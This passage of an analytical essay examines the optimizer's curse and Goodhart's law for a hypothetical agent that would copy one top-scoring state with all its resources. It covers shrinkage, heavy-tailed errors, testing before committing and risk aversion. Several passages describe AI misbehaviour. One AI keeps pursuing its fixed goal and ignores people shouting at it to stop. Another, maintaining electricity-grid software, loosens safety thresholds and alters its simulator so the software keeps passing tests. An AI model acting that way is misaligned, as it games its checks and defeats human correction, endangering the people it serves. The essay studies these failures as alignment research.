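An agent can catch some of these mistakes by simulating data from its fitted model and comparing them with the real data, as Mudd and colleagues recommend. An agent that believes τ is 2 and σ is 1 should expect scores with a standard deviation of 2.24. The real figure is 1.41, and with enough candidates the mismatch would be obvious. But if the agent believes τ is 1.32 and σ is 0.5, it should expect a standard deviation of 1.41, which matches the real scores. It then uses a factor of 0.875 and forecasts about 1,900. Adding candidates can't expose this error, because the agent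 can estimate only the sum of τ² and σ² from the scores. To separate them, it has to measure the same states more than once, and even then it will miss any error that repeats.

The noise model can also be wrong because someone filtered the scores before the agent saw them. Mudd and colleagues note that a Bayesian needs no extra adjustment for picking the best of many different product changes, but does need one if a company tests a single change repeatedly and counts only the tests that passed. If analysts scored every state three times and reported only the highest score, the errors would average 0.85σ instead of zero.

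### An error common to every candidate

Suppose every score is too high by the same amount, b, in addition to its own noise. As with the oil company's plans, this error gives no candidate an advantage, so comparing the candidates can't reveal it.

Shrinkage removes part of b if the agent's prior mean comes from a source other than the candidates. The forecast is then too high by B·b per unit, or 500 for a thousand units if b is 1 and B is one half. If the agent learns the prior mean from the candidates, the forecast is too high by the full 1,000, because the average score contains b and the agent shrinks towards a mean that is too high. This hierarchical method protects against a bad initial guess about the average state, but it discards the only outside information that could have counteracted b.

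The error makes the agent's choice worse only when it affects some candidates and not others. If a theory of welfare overestimates the value of every digital mind by 1 but is correct about human lives, the agent may copy a digital mind when a human life would have been better.

### Extreme scores and heavy-tailed noise

The examples with normal noise depend on very large errors being extremely rare. Heavy-tailed noise produces them much more often. The table gives the posterior mean for four scores when true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise also has a standard deviation of 1 in every column, but its shape differs. In the last column, the chance of an error larger than t falls roughly as 1/t³, a power law.

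| Score | Normal noise | Double-exponential noise | Power-law noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.41 | 0.42 |

With double-exponential noise, a state whose true value μ is well below V scores V with probability proportional to exp(−√2(V − μ)), which equals exp(−√2·V) times exp(√2·μ). Raising V multiplies this probability by the same factor for every such μ, so a higher score doesn't favour one true value over another, and the posterior mean levels off at √2. With power-law noise, an error of 11 is a little under half as likely as an error of 9, so a score of 10 is only weak evidence that a state is worth 1 and not −1, and the agent is left with little more than its prior. With normal noise, an error of 11 is about 500 million times less likely than an error of 9.

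An agent that wrongly assumes normal noise would forecast a value of 5 for a state that scored 10, about twelve times its actual expected value. It would also choose a worse state to copy, preferring this one over a state that scored 4 and has about three times the expected value.

A wider search makes this worse. About one power-law error in a million exceeds 60, so the best of a million candidates will typically score around 60 or more. For a score of 60, the agent would forecast 30 per unit but get about 0.07. It would have got roughly 1 by picking the highest of only ten scores.

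*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the general result for errors that are independent of true value. If the error's tail is thinner than an exponential, selecting for ever higher scores keeps raising the expected true value, whatever the tail of the true values. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true values have a sufficiently thinner tail, the expected true value of the selected states falls back to the average of all candidates. With normal distributions, a very high score is more likely to come from a fairly high value combined with a fairly large error than from an extreme amount of either. With heavy tails, one extreme component usually accounts for almost the entire score.

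*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) derives a rule of thumb for power-law errors. If ρ is the correlation between scores and true values across all candidates, keeping a smaller fraction of them than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is about half the candidates for a correlation of 0.9, and 14 per cent for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1 per cent without this risk requires a correlation of at least 0.99995. The copying agent keeps one candidate out of K, which is a far smaller fraction than any of these when K is large.

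If errors are independent of true value, the selected states are never worse than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. In one of their models, states with low true values tend to have the largest errors, and selecting for high scores drives the expected true value to its lowest possible level. Thin tails don't prevent this if the dependence is strong enough. Suppose true values and errors are both normally distributed, the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true values, and the correlation between the two is −0.75. By Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula, the expected true value is then minus a quarter of the score, so the top-scoring state is on average among the worst. Bostrom's lookup table, which eliminates the experience and scores higher per unit because it uses fewer resources, would produce this kind of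 dependence.

Heavy tails can also help if they are in the true values. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), further selection gradually goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's. Forethought expects value per unit of resources to be fat-tailed. If it is, and the noise is thin-tailed, a very high score is probably close to the true value.

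You can't tell from the scores whether the true values or the noise has the heavy tail. Swapping the two distributions in the last column of the table, so that true values follow the power law and the noise is normal, leaves the distribution of scores unchanged but raises the posterior mean for a score of 10 from 0.42 to 9.58. Tweedie's formula assumes normal noise, so it would give 9.58 in both cases. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggested averaging many independent evaluations of each option, which would thin the error's tail, but doubted that anyone could get truly independent evaluations in practice.

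### A search that finds the flaws

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control, an idea usually paraphrased as "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target." Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* combines this idea with the optimizer's curse. An agent that searches hard for high values of an imperfect measure tends to find places where the measure is too high. Yudkowsky thinks Smith and Winkler's remedy is vulnerable to the same process because it assumes that the prior and the stated variances are right. If they contain a large flaw, a wide enough search will probably find it.

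Suppose that the agent believes σ is 1 for every state, but that for one state in a thousand it is really 5. A search of ten candidates has only a 1 per cent chance of including one of these mislabelled states, so the error seldom matters. A search of a million candidates includes about a thousand of them, and the highest score among them will be about 16.5, compared with about 6.9 among the other states. The agent therefore copies a mislabelled state to all 1,000 units, forecasts a total of about 8,260 and gets about 640. The highest-scoring correctly labelled state would have delivered about 3,440, more than five times as much.

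One might hope that an agent would correct such flaws as it learned more. Yudkowsky's reply distinguishes three quantities. T is the formal target, the definition of value that the designers gave the agent. U is the agent's current estimate of T. The third quantity is what the designers truly value, which Yudkowsky calls V. It corresponds to the true value μ, not to the score V in the formulas above. The total error then has two parts:

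U − μ = (U − T) + (T − μ).

Evidence shrinks the gap between U and T but not the gap between T and μ, because the agent treats T as correct by definition.

In the ten-candidate example, suppose T equals the true value plus an error in the theory of welfare. This error differs from state to state and has a standard deviation of 1. Each measurement adds sampling noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. The agent knows about the sampling noise and has the right prior for μ, but it assumes the theory is exact.

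| Measurements of each state | Forecast total | Average total delivered | Standard deviation the agent states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,330 | 890 | 707 |
| 10 | 2,030 | 1,060 | 302 |
| 100 | 2,160 | 1,090 | 100 |
| Unlimited | 2,180 | 1,090 | 0 |

With more evidence, the agent chooses a little better and gets a better outcome. But the shortfall grows from 440 to 1,090 because the agent shrinks its scores less and less. Its stated uncertainty also disappears, and at 100 measurements the average shortfall is already more than ten times the agent's stated standard deviation. On a similar problem in econometrics, *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) quotes a 1982 remark by White that an estimator based on a wrong model still "converges to a well defined limit", which may not be the quantity anyone wanted to know.

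Yudkowsky gives an example in which designers tell an AI that human values are whatever human brains want, in some precisely defined sense. While the AI is still unsure what brains want, it treats human behaviour as evidence, so it takes notice when people tell it that killing the cat is bad. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and finds that, by the definition, the optimum is to feed people heroin. People shout at it to stop, but it has nothing left to learn about what brains want in the defined sense, so their shouting no longer changes its estimate. The AI's uncertainty had kept it away from outcomes where the definition was wrong, and better information removed that protection.

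*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a reason to expect the largest flaws among the highest scores. It distinguishes the "regressional" effect, in which selecting for a high measure also selects for noise, from the "extremal" effect, in which selection reaches cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal in the usual way. The extremal effect can arise because someone fitted a simple formula to ordinary cases, or because the relationship really changes beyond some point. Wind gauges, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. Shrinkage deals with the regressional effect, but the extremal effect is harder because the agent has no data on the unusual cases. The *AISC team report*, on agents that deliberately limit how hard they optimize, notes that the best-looking actions usually lie outside the region where designers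 know the true values, so the agent has to rely heavily on its prior about how trustworthy the measure is. For an agent seeking the best possible mind, most of the top candidates would probably lie outside that region too.

Yudkowsky says that nobody has convincingly worked out the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse, and he offers a case where it does little harm. If the measure and the goal follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, the goal will be less extreme than the measure, but picking the highest measure is still the best way to get a high value of the goal. This was the situation of the agent that wrongly believed τ was 2, which made a poor forecast but couldn't have chosen better. Later results on tails supply some of the missing conditions. They show that the good outcome in the normal case depends on thin-tailed errors as well as on correlation, so it is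 weak evidence about a search whose errors might have any shape.

### Whether any prior is defensible

Chris Smith, a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that agents in poorly understood fields can get the prior right at all. Smith wrote *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019) in response to writers who recommended the Bayesian correction for choosing among charitable causes. One of them, Luke Muehlhauser, had called the solution "rather straightforward" in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

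Chris Smith accepts that the method may be excellent for an organisation with many past forecasts and precise measurements of the results. For anyone without such a record, he considers it a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires something nobody has, which in this case is the prior. One atheist might put the probability that an all-powerful god exists at 10 per cent, another at 1 per cent and another at 0.001 per cent. None could explain why their figure was better than the others, but a calculation would treat each as a precise input. Smith also rejects the solution of assuming that all possibilities are equally likely, because he thinks a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution.

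In the EA Forum discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a commenter replied that people can always specify a prior, and that any particular prior is as hard to attack as it is to defend. A stronger reply is that refusing to choose a prior amounts to choosing an infinitely wide one, which is a bad choice for most purposes. An agent that takes its scores at face value uses a shrinkage factor of one, which the formula gives for an infinitely wide prior.

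The same commenter argued that a decision depends on how the options rank, not on the level of the estimates, and that the curse affects the ranking only when some options are better understood than others. This is right for equally noisy estimates with thin tails, and disputes about τ then affect only the forecast. But the copying agent would probably have to compare familiar kinds of life with unfamiliar ones. Suppose a familiar life scores 2 with noise of 0.5, an unfamiliar mind scores 6 with noise of 3, and the prior mean for both is 0.

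| Prior standard deviation (τ) | Familiar life | Unfamiliar mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 3.84 |

The order reverses when τ is about 2.03. Two scores are far too few for the agent to tell whether τ is 1 or 4, and the answer determines which state gets all the agent's resources. So Smith's complaint is strongest in the comparisons that the commenter conceded were affected.

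The agent can still average over the possible priors. If it gives more than about 35 per cent of the weight to a τ of 4, and the rest to a τ of 1, the unfamiliar mind has the higher expected value. This gives a definite answer, but someone who thinks no value of τ is defensible will probably say the same of the weights.

Smith didn't claim a complete solution. He suggested favouring options that look good under several models, testing models where results come back quickly, and learning more. The commenter objected that this is sensible advice for evaluating any project, even one picked at random, so it isn't specific to the curse. Another point in the discussion was that counting the models that favour each option creates a new score with its own errors, so the option with the highest count will tend to be a lucky one. In a later debate, a reader of *The best cause will disappoint you* still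 preferred combining several perspectives to correcting one long calculation, arguing that successful forecasting systems in most fields work that way.

Abram Demski had claimed that Bayesian reasoning eliminates the regressional effect, but came to think that this requires the prior to be right, or at least to include the truth among its hypotheses. His *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* proposes requiring calibration instead, which means that nobody can improve the agent's estimates by systematically raising or lowering those of a given size. An agent can achieve this without the right prior if it keeps comparing its forecasts with results. But Demski notes that calibration offers little assurance about extreme values the agent has rarely met. An agent that commits all its resources to a single choice also learns the result too late to use it.

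Other decision rules don't rely on a single prior, such as choosing the option with the best worst case. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that anyone who adopts such a cautious rule needs a good reason to expect it to work, and that a Bayesian could include that reason in their probabilities and weigh it against other possible gains.

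## Whether a corrected maximizer should still copy one state

Suppose the agent includes every reason for caution in its probabilities, and its posterior means are right on average. It no longer expects to be disappointed. Four premises together imply that it should still allocate all N of its units to one state.

1. The objective is additive, so the total is the sum of what every unit is worth.
2. The agent is risk-neutral, so it ranks allocations by their expected total.
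3. The agent has properly shrunk its estimates, so each posterior mean m_i is the expected true value of state i given everything the agent knows.
4. The agent can learn nothing more before it commits its resources.

Because of the fourth premise, the agent has to choose the fractions w_i now, and they cannot depend on anything it finds out later. Expected values add up even when the errors are correlated, so

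E[Total | scores] = N·Σ w_i E[μ_i | scores] = N·Σ w_i m_i.

This is the formula for known values with m_i in place of μ_i, so the optimum again puts all the weight on one state, the one with the highest posterior mean. The formula does not include s, the remaining uncertainty about each state.

In the example with three states, the posterior means were 8.05 for A, 9.15 for B and 6.7 for C. Copying B has an expected total of 9,150, compared with about 7,970 for an even three-way split. The posterior means already take into account the 29 per cent chance that A is better than B. Moving one unit from B to A would raise the total in that case, but on average it lowers the total by 1.1.

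The conclusion holds no matter how small B's lead is. If A's posterior mean were 9.14, the agent should still give everything to B, although moving half of its 1,000 units to A would lower the expected total by only 5. A very slight aversion to risk would then justify a split.

### The premise that the curse attacks

The optimizer's curse undermines only the third premise. The top-scoring state's raw score is not its expected true value, so an agent that puts raw scores into the formula miscalculates the expected total and sometimes picks the wrong state. The curse gives no reason to think that value isn't additive across copies or that a wider spread of outcomes is bad in itself.

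The same argument applies after the agent replaces the scores with posterior means. The correction can change which state the agent copies, as it did in Yudkowsky's example of ten actions with unequal noise, but the agent still copies only one.

A risk-neutral agent that doubts it has shrunk its estimates properly has a reason to reconsider which state to copy, but no reason to copy two. Doubt about the prior can decide the ranking, as it did in the comparison between a familiar life and an unfamiliar mind. But once the agent has taken a weighted average over the possible priors, each state has a single expected value, and the agent can split without loss only if two states tie exactly for first place. Someone who thinks no set of weights is defensible can reject this argument, since it requires an expected value for each state, but they need a different decision rule before they can recommend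 a split.

### Armstrong's robot

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot in a similar position. The robot is on a row of three squares, and each turn it can move one square or stay put. It has two possible goals and cannot find out which is right. Every turn on the left square is worth 1 under the first goal, and every turn on the right square is worth 1 under the second. The robot gives the first goal a probability of 50.1 per cent and the second 49.9 per cent.

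The best policy is to go left and stay there. Over 1,000 turns, staying on the left has an expected value of 501 and staying on the right 499. Shuttling between the two ends has an expected value of about 250, because the robot spends half its turns on the worthless middle square.

Armstrong grants that it feels wrong for such a small difference in probability to make one goal irrelevant. In response, he imagines consulting someone who cares only about turns on the right square, before anyone knows the probabilities. This person knows that the robot will be unsure between their goal and one incompatible rival, and that either is equally likely to be the favourite. Armstrong thinks they would clearly want the robot to pursue whichever goal turns out more probable. That policy gives them an even chance of getting nearly all the turns, which is worth about 500 on average, whereas shuttling would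 give them 250. Someone who cares only about the left square would agree for the same reason. Both endorse the policy beforehand (ex ante), and the loser objects only after learning the probabilities (ex post).

The policy looks good in this comparison largely because shuttling wastes turns. If the robot spent 500 turns on the left and then crossed over once, each goal would get about 500 turns for certain. Backing the favourite would be only slightly better. If the probabilities are reliable, the favourite is the right goal 50.1 per cent of the time, so the right goal gets 501 turns on average. A person who disliked gambles would ask for the half-and-half policy. The endorsement therefore also assumes risk neutrality and can't be an independent argument for it.

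Armstrong also considers a square that partly serves both goals. It is worth 0.7 per turn under the left goal and 0.5 under the right goal, so its expected value is about 0.60, which beats 0.501. The robot should go to that square and stay there. It is still repeating one state, though the compromise can look like diversification. The copying agent could likewise find that the best candidate is a life with several good features, and use all its resources to make copies of that life.

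According to Armstrong, people fear this kind of single-minded optimization because they suspect that the real case differs from the robot's. The right goal may be missing from the list, or the robot may give it too low a probability because it is complicated. Some goals may also be much easier to score highly on than others. These are all faults in the estimates, so they fall under the third premise. He also discusses diminishing returns, which would make the robot keep visiting both squares, but diminishing returns contradict additivity.

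### An agent that only ranks its options

If the shortfall is only a gap between forecast and result, an agent that makes no forecasts cannot have one. A commenter made this point in reply to *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* (Worley, 2019), a post arguing that most proposals for aligning AI with human values will fail under strong optimization. The commenter imagined an AI that can tell which of any two options is probably better but cannot estimate how good either is. This AI could never be systematically disappointed, but it would take the same actions as an AI that made the same comparisons and also predicted the results, so the commenter saw no reason to prefer either.

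Worley suspected that something like the curse would affect the ranking agent too, but knew of no proof. The ranking agent still has regret, which is the same with or without a forecast. In the example with ten candidates, an agent that only ranks them gets exactly as much as agents that forecast 2,180 or 1,090. Another commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* noted that the curse disappoints optimizers without making them worse off than people who don't optimize. This is right for the ten candidates, since picking one at random would yield nothing on average. Heavy-tailed noise can almost eliminate the advantage of optimizing, and optimizers can end up worse off if the noise depends on the true values, as when the worst states have the largest errors.

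An agent that only ranks the states can't tell whether to investigate further before copying the winner, because a ranking doesn't show how large the winner's lead is or how uncertain that lead is. An agent that treats its raw scores as exact can calculate the lead, but it sees no uncertainty for an investigation to resolve. The Bayesian correction estimates both the lead and its uncertainty, so it can be worth making even when it leaves the ranking unchanged.

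### Giving to one charity

Economists and philosophers have debated the same argument in philanthropy. In *Giving your all*, a Slate article, Landsburg (1997) argued that people who care only about the recipients should give everything to the charity they think most deserving. His example was a choice between CARE, which fights hunger, and the American Cancer Society.

Landsburg's argument depends on the gift being small compared with the problem. Suppose a charity's benefit per dollar falls by 1 per cent for every extra million dollars it receives. A $200 gift then lowers the benefit per dollar by only 0.0002 per cent. For practical purposes, the second $100 does as much good as the first, so a small donor can treat benefits as additive and does best by giving everything to the charity with the highest benefit per dollar. The copying agent controls all the resources, so it can't justify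 additivity in this way and has to assume that the millionth copy is worth as much as the first.

The article uses a thought experiment to test whether donors believe that their first gift changes which cause is more urgent. Someone plans to give $100 to CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow, then hears that a stranger is giving $100 to CARE. If $100 to CARE were enough to make cancer the more urgent cause, the stranger's gift would do as well as the donor's own, and the donor could skip CARE, but Landsburg doubts that anyone would.

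He also answers donors who diversify because they don't know which charity is best. If CARE is the donor's best guess for the first $100, it is still the best guess for the second, however flawed that guess may be. This is correct if the donor learns nothing between the two gifts.

Real donors rarely follow this advice. In an experiment by Clair Null, 200 donors divided a gift between a charity they already supported and several international development charities. Most gave to more than one development charity, even though the charities had similar missions and some attracted more matching funds than others. Splitting lost them matching funds worth 25 per cent of their gifts. About two thirds of those who split did so for the personal satisfaction of giving, and the rest seemed averse to risk. Personal satisfaction doesn't give the copying agent a reason to split, because its objective counts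 only the value of the copies.

In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) defends the single-charity conclusion for simple cases. He argues that people may be cautious on their own behalf but should maximize expected welfare when they choose for others, which bears on the second premise. He accepts that in realistic cases someone maximizing expected value can have good reasons to give to several charities, but thinks the most persuasive ones apply to large grant-making institutions.

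One of those reasons doesn't apply to the copying agent, even though the agent is larger than any grant-maker. *Philanthropic diversification*, an entry on the EA Forum, explains that a very large gift to one charity runs into diminishing returns until that charity is no longer the best option. The agent doesn't face diminishing returns, because every copy takes the same resources and adds the same value. But a large funder can also learn from its early grants. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, recommends funding many new charities to see which work best, because nobody can reliably pick the most successful one in advance.

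Felix Salmon's reply to Landsburg, *On giving to charity*, describes a donor who gives a full year's budget of $1,000 to cancer research in January. Later that year an earthquake devastates Honduras, and the donor now thinks the survivors need the money more. Salmon concluded that charity budgets are not really fixed. But if the budget is fixed, the case is a reason to hold some money back rather than to split it in January, since giving $500 to each of two charities would also have left nothing for Honduras.

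### The value of testing before copying

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the same issue in a comment on Armstrong's post, which assumes that the robot can't learn which goal is right. If the robot can gather information, Shah wrote, it is almost always worse to optimize the most likely goal or the average of the goals. Armstrong agreed. In his example, staying on the left is worth 501 over 1,000 turns, while a robot that knew the right goal from the start would get nearly 1,000. A robot that doesn't know should therefore be willing to use up to about 499 turns to find out.

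Decision analysts call the most that any investigation could be worth the expected value of perfect information. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) defines it as the difference between choosing after the uncertainty is resolved and choosing before. Per unit of resources, this is

E[max μ_i] − max E[μ_i].

For the 1,000 units in the ten-candidate example, an investigation can be worth at most about 450, which is the average regret. The limit is lower for an investigation that covers only some of the unknowns, and *Value of Information* (2017) calls this lower limit the expected value of partial perfect information.

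Suppose the agent can learn the true values of only the two top-scoring states. The posterior means of these two average 1.09 and 0.71, a lead of 0.38. Let D be the runner-up's true value minus the winner's. Each true value has a remaining variance of 0.5, so D follows a bell curve with a mean of −0.38 and a standard deviation of √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1. The agent will switch to the runner-up if D is positive, which happens 35 per cent of the time, and will otherwise copy the winner as planned. With Φ(x) for the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x, the expected gain per unit is

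E[max(D, 0)] = φ(0.38) − 0.38·(1 − Φ(0.38)) ≈ 0.371 − 0.134 = 0.237.

For 1,000 units the gain is 237, which raises the expected total from about 1,090 to 1,325. These figures assume the average lead. Averaged over all possible leads, the expected total is about 1,345, because testing gains more when the lead is narrow than it loses when the lead is wide. Permanently splitting the resources between the same two states would reduce the total to 900. An agent gains from having two candidates only if it can still choose between them after learning more.

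The gain depends on how close the contest is.

| Winner's lead in posterior mean | Chance that the runner-up is better | Expected gain from learning both values (1,000 units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 399 |
| 0.38 | 35% | 237 |
| 1 | 16% | 83 |
| 2 | 2% | 8 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.4 |

*An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability* (2025) finds a similar pattern for an investor who can't undo an investment. In its numerical experiments, knowing how profitable the project is helps most when the investor's initial belief is in the middle of the range. An investor who is nearly certain either way will rarely change course.

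If gathering information doesn't itself reduce the total, the information can't lower the expected total, because the agent can always ignore it. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) proves this for any finite list of options, and shows that the gain from delaying a commitment is zero only if one option is best in every possible case. If gathering the information does reduce the total, that loss can exceed the gain.

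### What a trial costs

The agent could test each state by making a few copies of it and measuring how they turn out. Suppose each copy gives one reading of the state's true value, with independent noise of standard deviation α. The resources used to copy the worse state are partly wasted, and this waste grows in proportion to n, the number of trial copies of each state.

A trial that is too small leads to mistakes when the agent allocates the rest. After n readings, the agent's error is roughly α/√n, and it is likely to choose wrongly only if the true values are closer together than that. The probability of this is roughly proportional to 1/√n, and a wrong choice loses about 1/√n per unit, so the expected loss over N units is proportional to N/n. The trial itself adds a loss proportional to n, so the total is smallest when n is proportional to √N.

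Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, derive the exact formula for marketers who test two versions of an advertisement or web page on some customers and give the better one to the rest. For two options that look equally good beforehand, the best trial size is at most

n = √N·α/(2s).

With α = 1 and s = 0.71, the exact formula gives about 21 copies of each state when N is 1,000, together 4 per cent of the resources. When N is a million, it gives about 706 copies of each, together 0.14 per cent. Feit and Berman also prove that the expected loss, compared with knowing the better option in advance, is at most 3α√N/√π, which is about 54 when N is 1,000 and about 1,700 when N is a million.

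The formula still works well in the ten-candidate example, even though the winner looks better than the runner-up by 0.38. Testing 21 copies of each state and then copying the better one yields about 1,290 from 1,000 units, compared with 1,325 if the agent knew both values perfectly. A conventional significance test would need about 109 copies of each to detect a difference of 0.38 with 80 per cent power at the usual threshold. Feit and Berman recommend the smaller trial because choosing the worse of two nearly equal options loses very little value.

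Testing more states less thoroughly can be better still. Four trial copies of each of the ten candidates use 40 units, about as many as before, and bring the average total to about 1,350. This is as good as perfect knowledge of the top two, because the best state is sometimes further down the list. An agent with vast resources can use trials to remove nearly all the regret. With a million units, it could make 220 trial copies of every candidate and get about 1,532,000, compared with 1,539,000 for perfect knowledge and about 1,088,000 for copying at once.

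An agent that irreversibly turns all its resources into copies of the winner forfeits the gain from testing first. If it could convert existing copies into something else, it would lose less, because the first copies would serve as a trial. In the example with 1,000 units, the agent gains about 132 by learning only the winner's true value, a little over half of what it gains by learning both values. It learns nothing about the runner-up unless it makes some copies of that too.

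Some trials would take a very long time. One of Forethought's candidates for the best arrangement was a planet with a history lasting an epoch, and the agent might lose resources while it waited for the result. In the example, waiting to learn the true values of the top two is worthwhile if the agent loses less than about 18 per cent of its resources by waiting, since 82 per cent of 1,325 is about 1,090. The agent would be right not to wait if the winner's lead were large or if waiting would lose a very large share of the resources.

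Denying the fourth premise justifies dividing some of the resources for a while. Once the trial is over and the agent has nothing more to learn, the other three premises again require it to put all remaining resources into one state. If new information keeps arriving, the agent may have reason to keep a few trials running, but their share of the resources can be very small when N is large.

### Trials that repeat the error

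The gain of 237 depends on the trial revealing the true value μ. If the agent scores the trial copies with a mistaken theory of welfare, the trial reveals only the value the theory assigns them. Suppose the noise in the original scores still has a variance of 1, half of which comes from sampling and half from errors in the theory that differ from state to state. Even if the agent knows how unreliable the theory is, and the trial removes all the sampling noise for the top two states, the expected gain is only about 88. If all the noise comes from the theory, the trial reproduces the original scores exactly and the gain is zero.

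An agent that trusts the theory completely would take the same results as confirmation. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse an extreme case, in which an agent knows everything about how its environment works but pursues an imperfect measure of what its designer wants. They assume, among other conditions, that a capable agent with an arbitrary goal would do much more harm than one acting at random, and prove that a measure can then be safe only if it contains a prohibitively large amount of information about the designer's preferences. The conditions are strong, and a theory of welfare might be much closer to the truth than the measures they have in mind. But in their model, an agent can know everything an action will cause and still not know how good the result is.

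They illustrate this with an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The AI's score depends on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the software keeps passing. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A trial scored the same way would favour the change unless a blackout occurred during it.

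The copying agent would need evidence about the theory itself, such as an independent test of whether a design has experiences at all. In the example where half the noise comes from the theory, also correcting the theory's errors for the top two states would raise the gain from 88 back to 237. An agent that commits irreversibly gives up that gain too, and could not recover it by making more copies under the old theory.

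## Risk aversion, robustness and evidence from investment portfolios

An agent that has learned all it can may still have a reason to split if it dislikes uncertainty about the total. The second premise, risk neutrality, does not hold for such an agent. Whether it should split then depends on the winner's lead, the remaining uncertainty and N.

### How much caution it takes

Suppose the agent ranks allocations by the expected total minus a penalty for variance:

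E[Total] − (λ/2)·Var[Total].

The number λ measures how much the agent dislikes spread, and is zero for a risk-neutral agent. If the posteriors are independent and all have the same standard deviation s, this equals

N·Σ w_i m_i − (λ/2)·N²s²·Σ w_i².

Start with everything in the winner, state 1, and move a small fraction ε of the resources to the runner-up, state 2. The expected total falls by N(m₁ − m₂)ε. The sum of squared shares falls from 1 to about 1 − 2ε, so the penalty falls by λN²s²ε. Copying therefore stays optimal only if

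m₁ − m₂ ≥ λNs².

If this first small move doesn't help, no larger one will, because each further unit moved saves less variance than the one before.

In the ten-candidate example, the average lead is 0.38 and s² is 0.5, so the agent should copy the winner only if λN is at most 0.76. With 1,000 units, the penalty for copying is then at most 190, half of the winner's lead over the whole allocation. The agent should therefore start to split once it would give up more than 190 of its expected 1,090 to remove the uncertainty. If two states tie for first place, it should split if it dislikes spread at all.

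The runner-up's uncertainty doesn't affect the condition, since a very small holding of that state adds almost no variance. If the states have different spreads, s is the winner's spread. If the errors for any two states have a correlation of ρ, splitting removes less variance, so (1 − ρ)s² replaces s² in the condition. A correlation of 0.5 doubles the limit on λN to 1.52.

The Bayesian correction, surprisingly, makes no difference here when all the states share a prior and are equally noisy. Shrinkage multiplies the winner's lead by B, but the remaining variance is Bσ², so B cancels and the condition becomes

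V₁ − V₂ ≥ λNσ².

An agent that knows how noisy its scores are but never shrinks them therefore divides its resources exactly as an agent that shrinks them would. It has to recognise the noise to see any risk, but it doesn't have to correct for the optimizer's curse.

### Caution and scale

When the condition fails, each state whose posterior mean is above a cutoff c receives the share (m_i − c)/(λNs²), and the agent sets c so that the shares add up to one. The table applies this rule to the ten candidates, with λ = 0.001 and the posterior means set to their averages.

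| Units (N) | λN | Share of the top state | States that receive resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 100% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 88% | 2 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 67% | 3 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 12% | 10 |

The expected gain from copying grows in proportion to N, but the variance grows with N². An agent with a fixed λ therefore becomes more reluctant to copy as its resources increase. With 100,000 units, it puts about 8 per cent into the lowest-ranked state, even though it expects each copy of that state to be worth −1.09. If it could leave resources idle, at a value of zero, it would use only about 5,200 units, however many it had. This behaviour is hard to defend in an agent that aims to create as much value as it can.

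An agent can instead judge risk relative to the size of the stakes. If λ equals k/N for some constant k, the condition becomes m₁ − m₂ ≥ ks², which doesn't depend on N. Risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended, also makes the choice independent of N. It gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. In one simple version, the agent values a gamble at the expected value of the worse of two independent draws from it.

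For a normally distributed total, this equals the mean minus 0.56 standard deviations. Copying is optimal if the lead is at least 0.56s, or about 0.40 in the example. The lead of 0.38 is slightly too small, so the agent moves about 4 per cent of its resources to the runner-up, whether it has a thousand units or a billion.

### Whether an impartial agent should be cautious

People usually have a good reason to be cautious with their own money, because each extra pound benefits them less than the last. That reason doesn't apply when the objective is additive. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* starts from the "knee-jerk" answer that an altruist should be risk neutral, since twice as much money can do twice as much good, at least for a donor who is small compared with the cause.

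The objection to caution is that it sacrifices value for no benefit. An agent that prefers a certain 400 to an even chance of 0 or 1,000 gives up 100 units of expected value, and having a predictable total makes nobody better off in any of the resulting worlds.

Zhao thinks the existing arguments for maximizing expected value don't support it over risk-averse rules, and offers a new one in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. The new argument is that each choice belongs to a larger series, and over the whole series all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer to always take the option with the highest expected value. This works because good and bad luck tend to offset each other over many separate choices, so the argument is much weaker for an agent that makes one choice and commits everything to copies that share the same μ.

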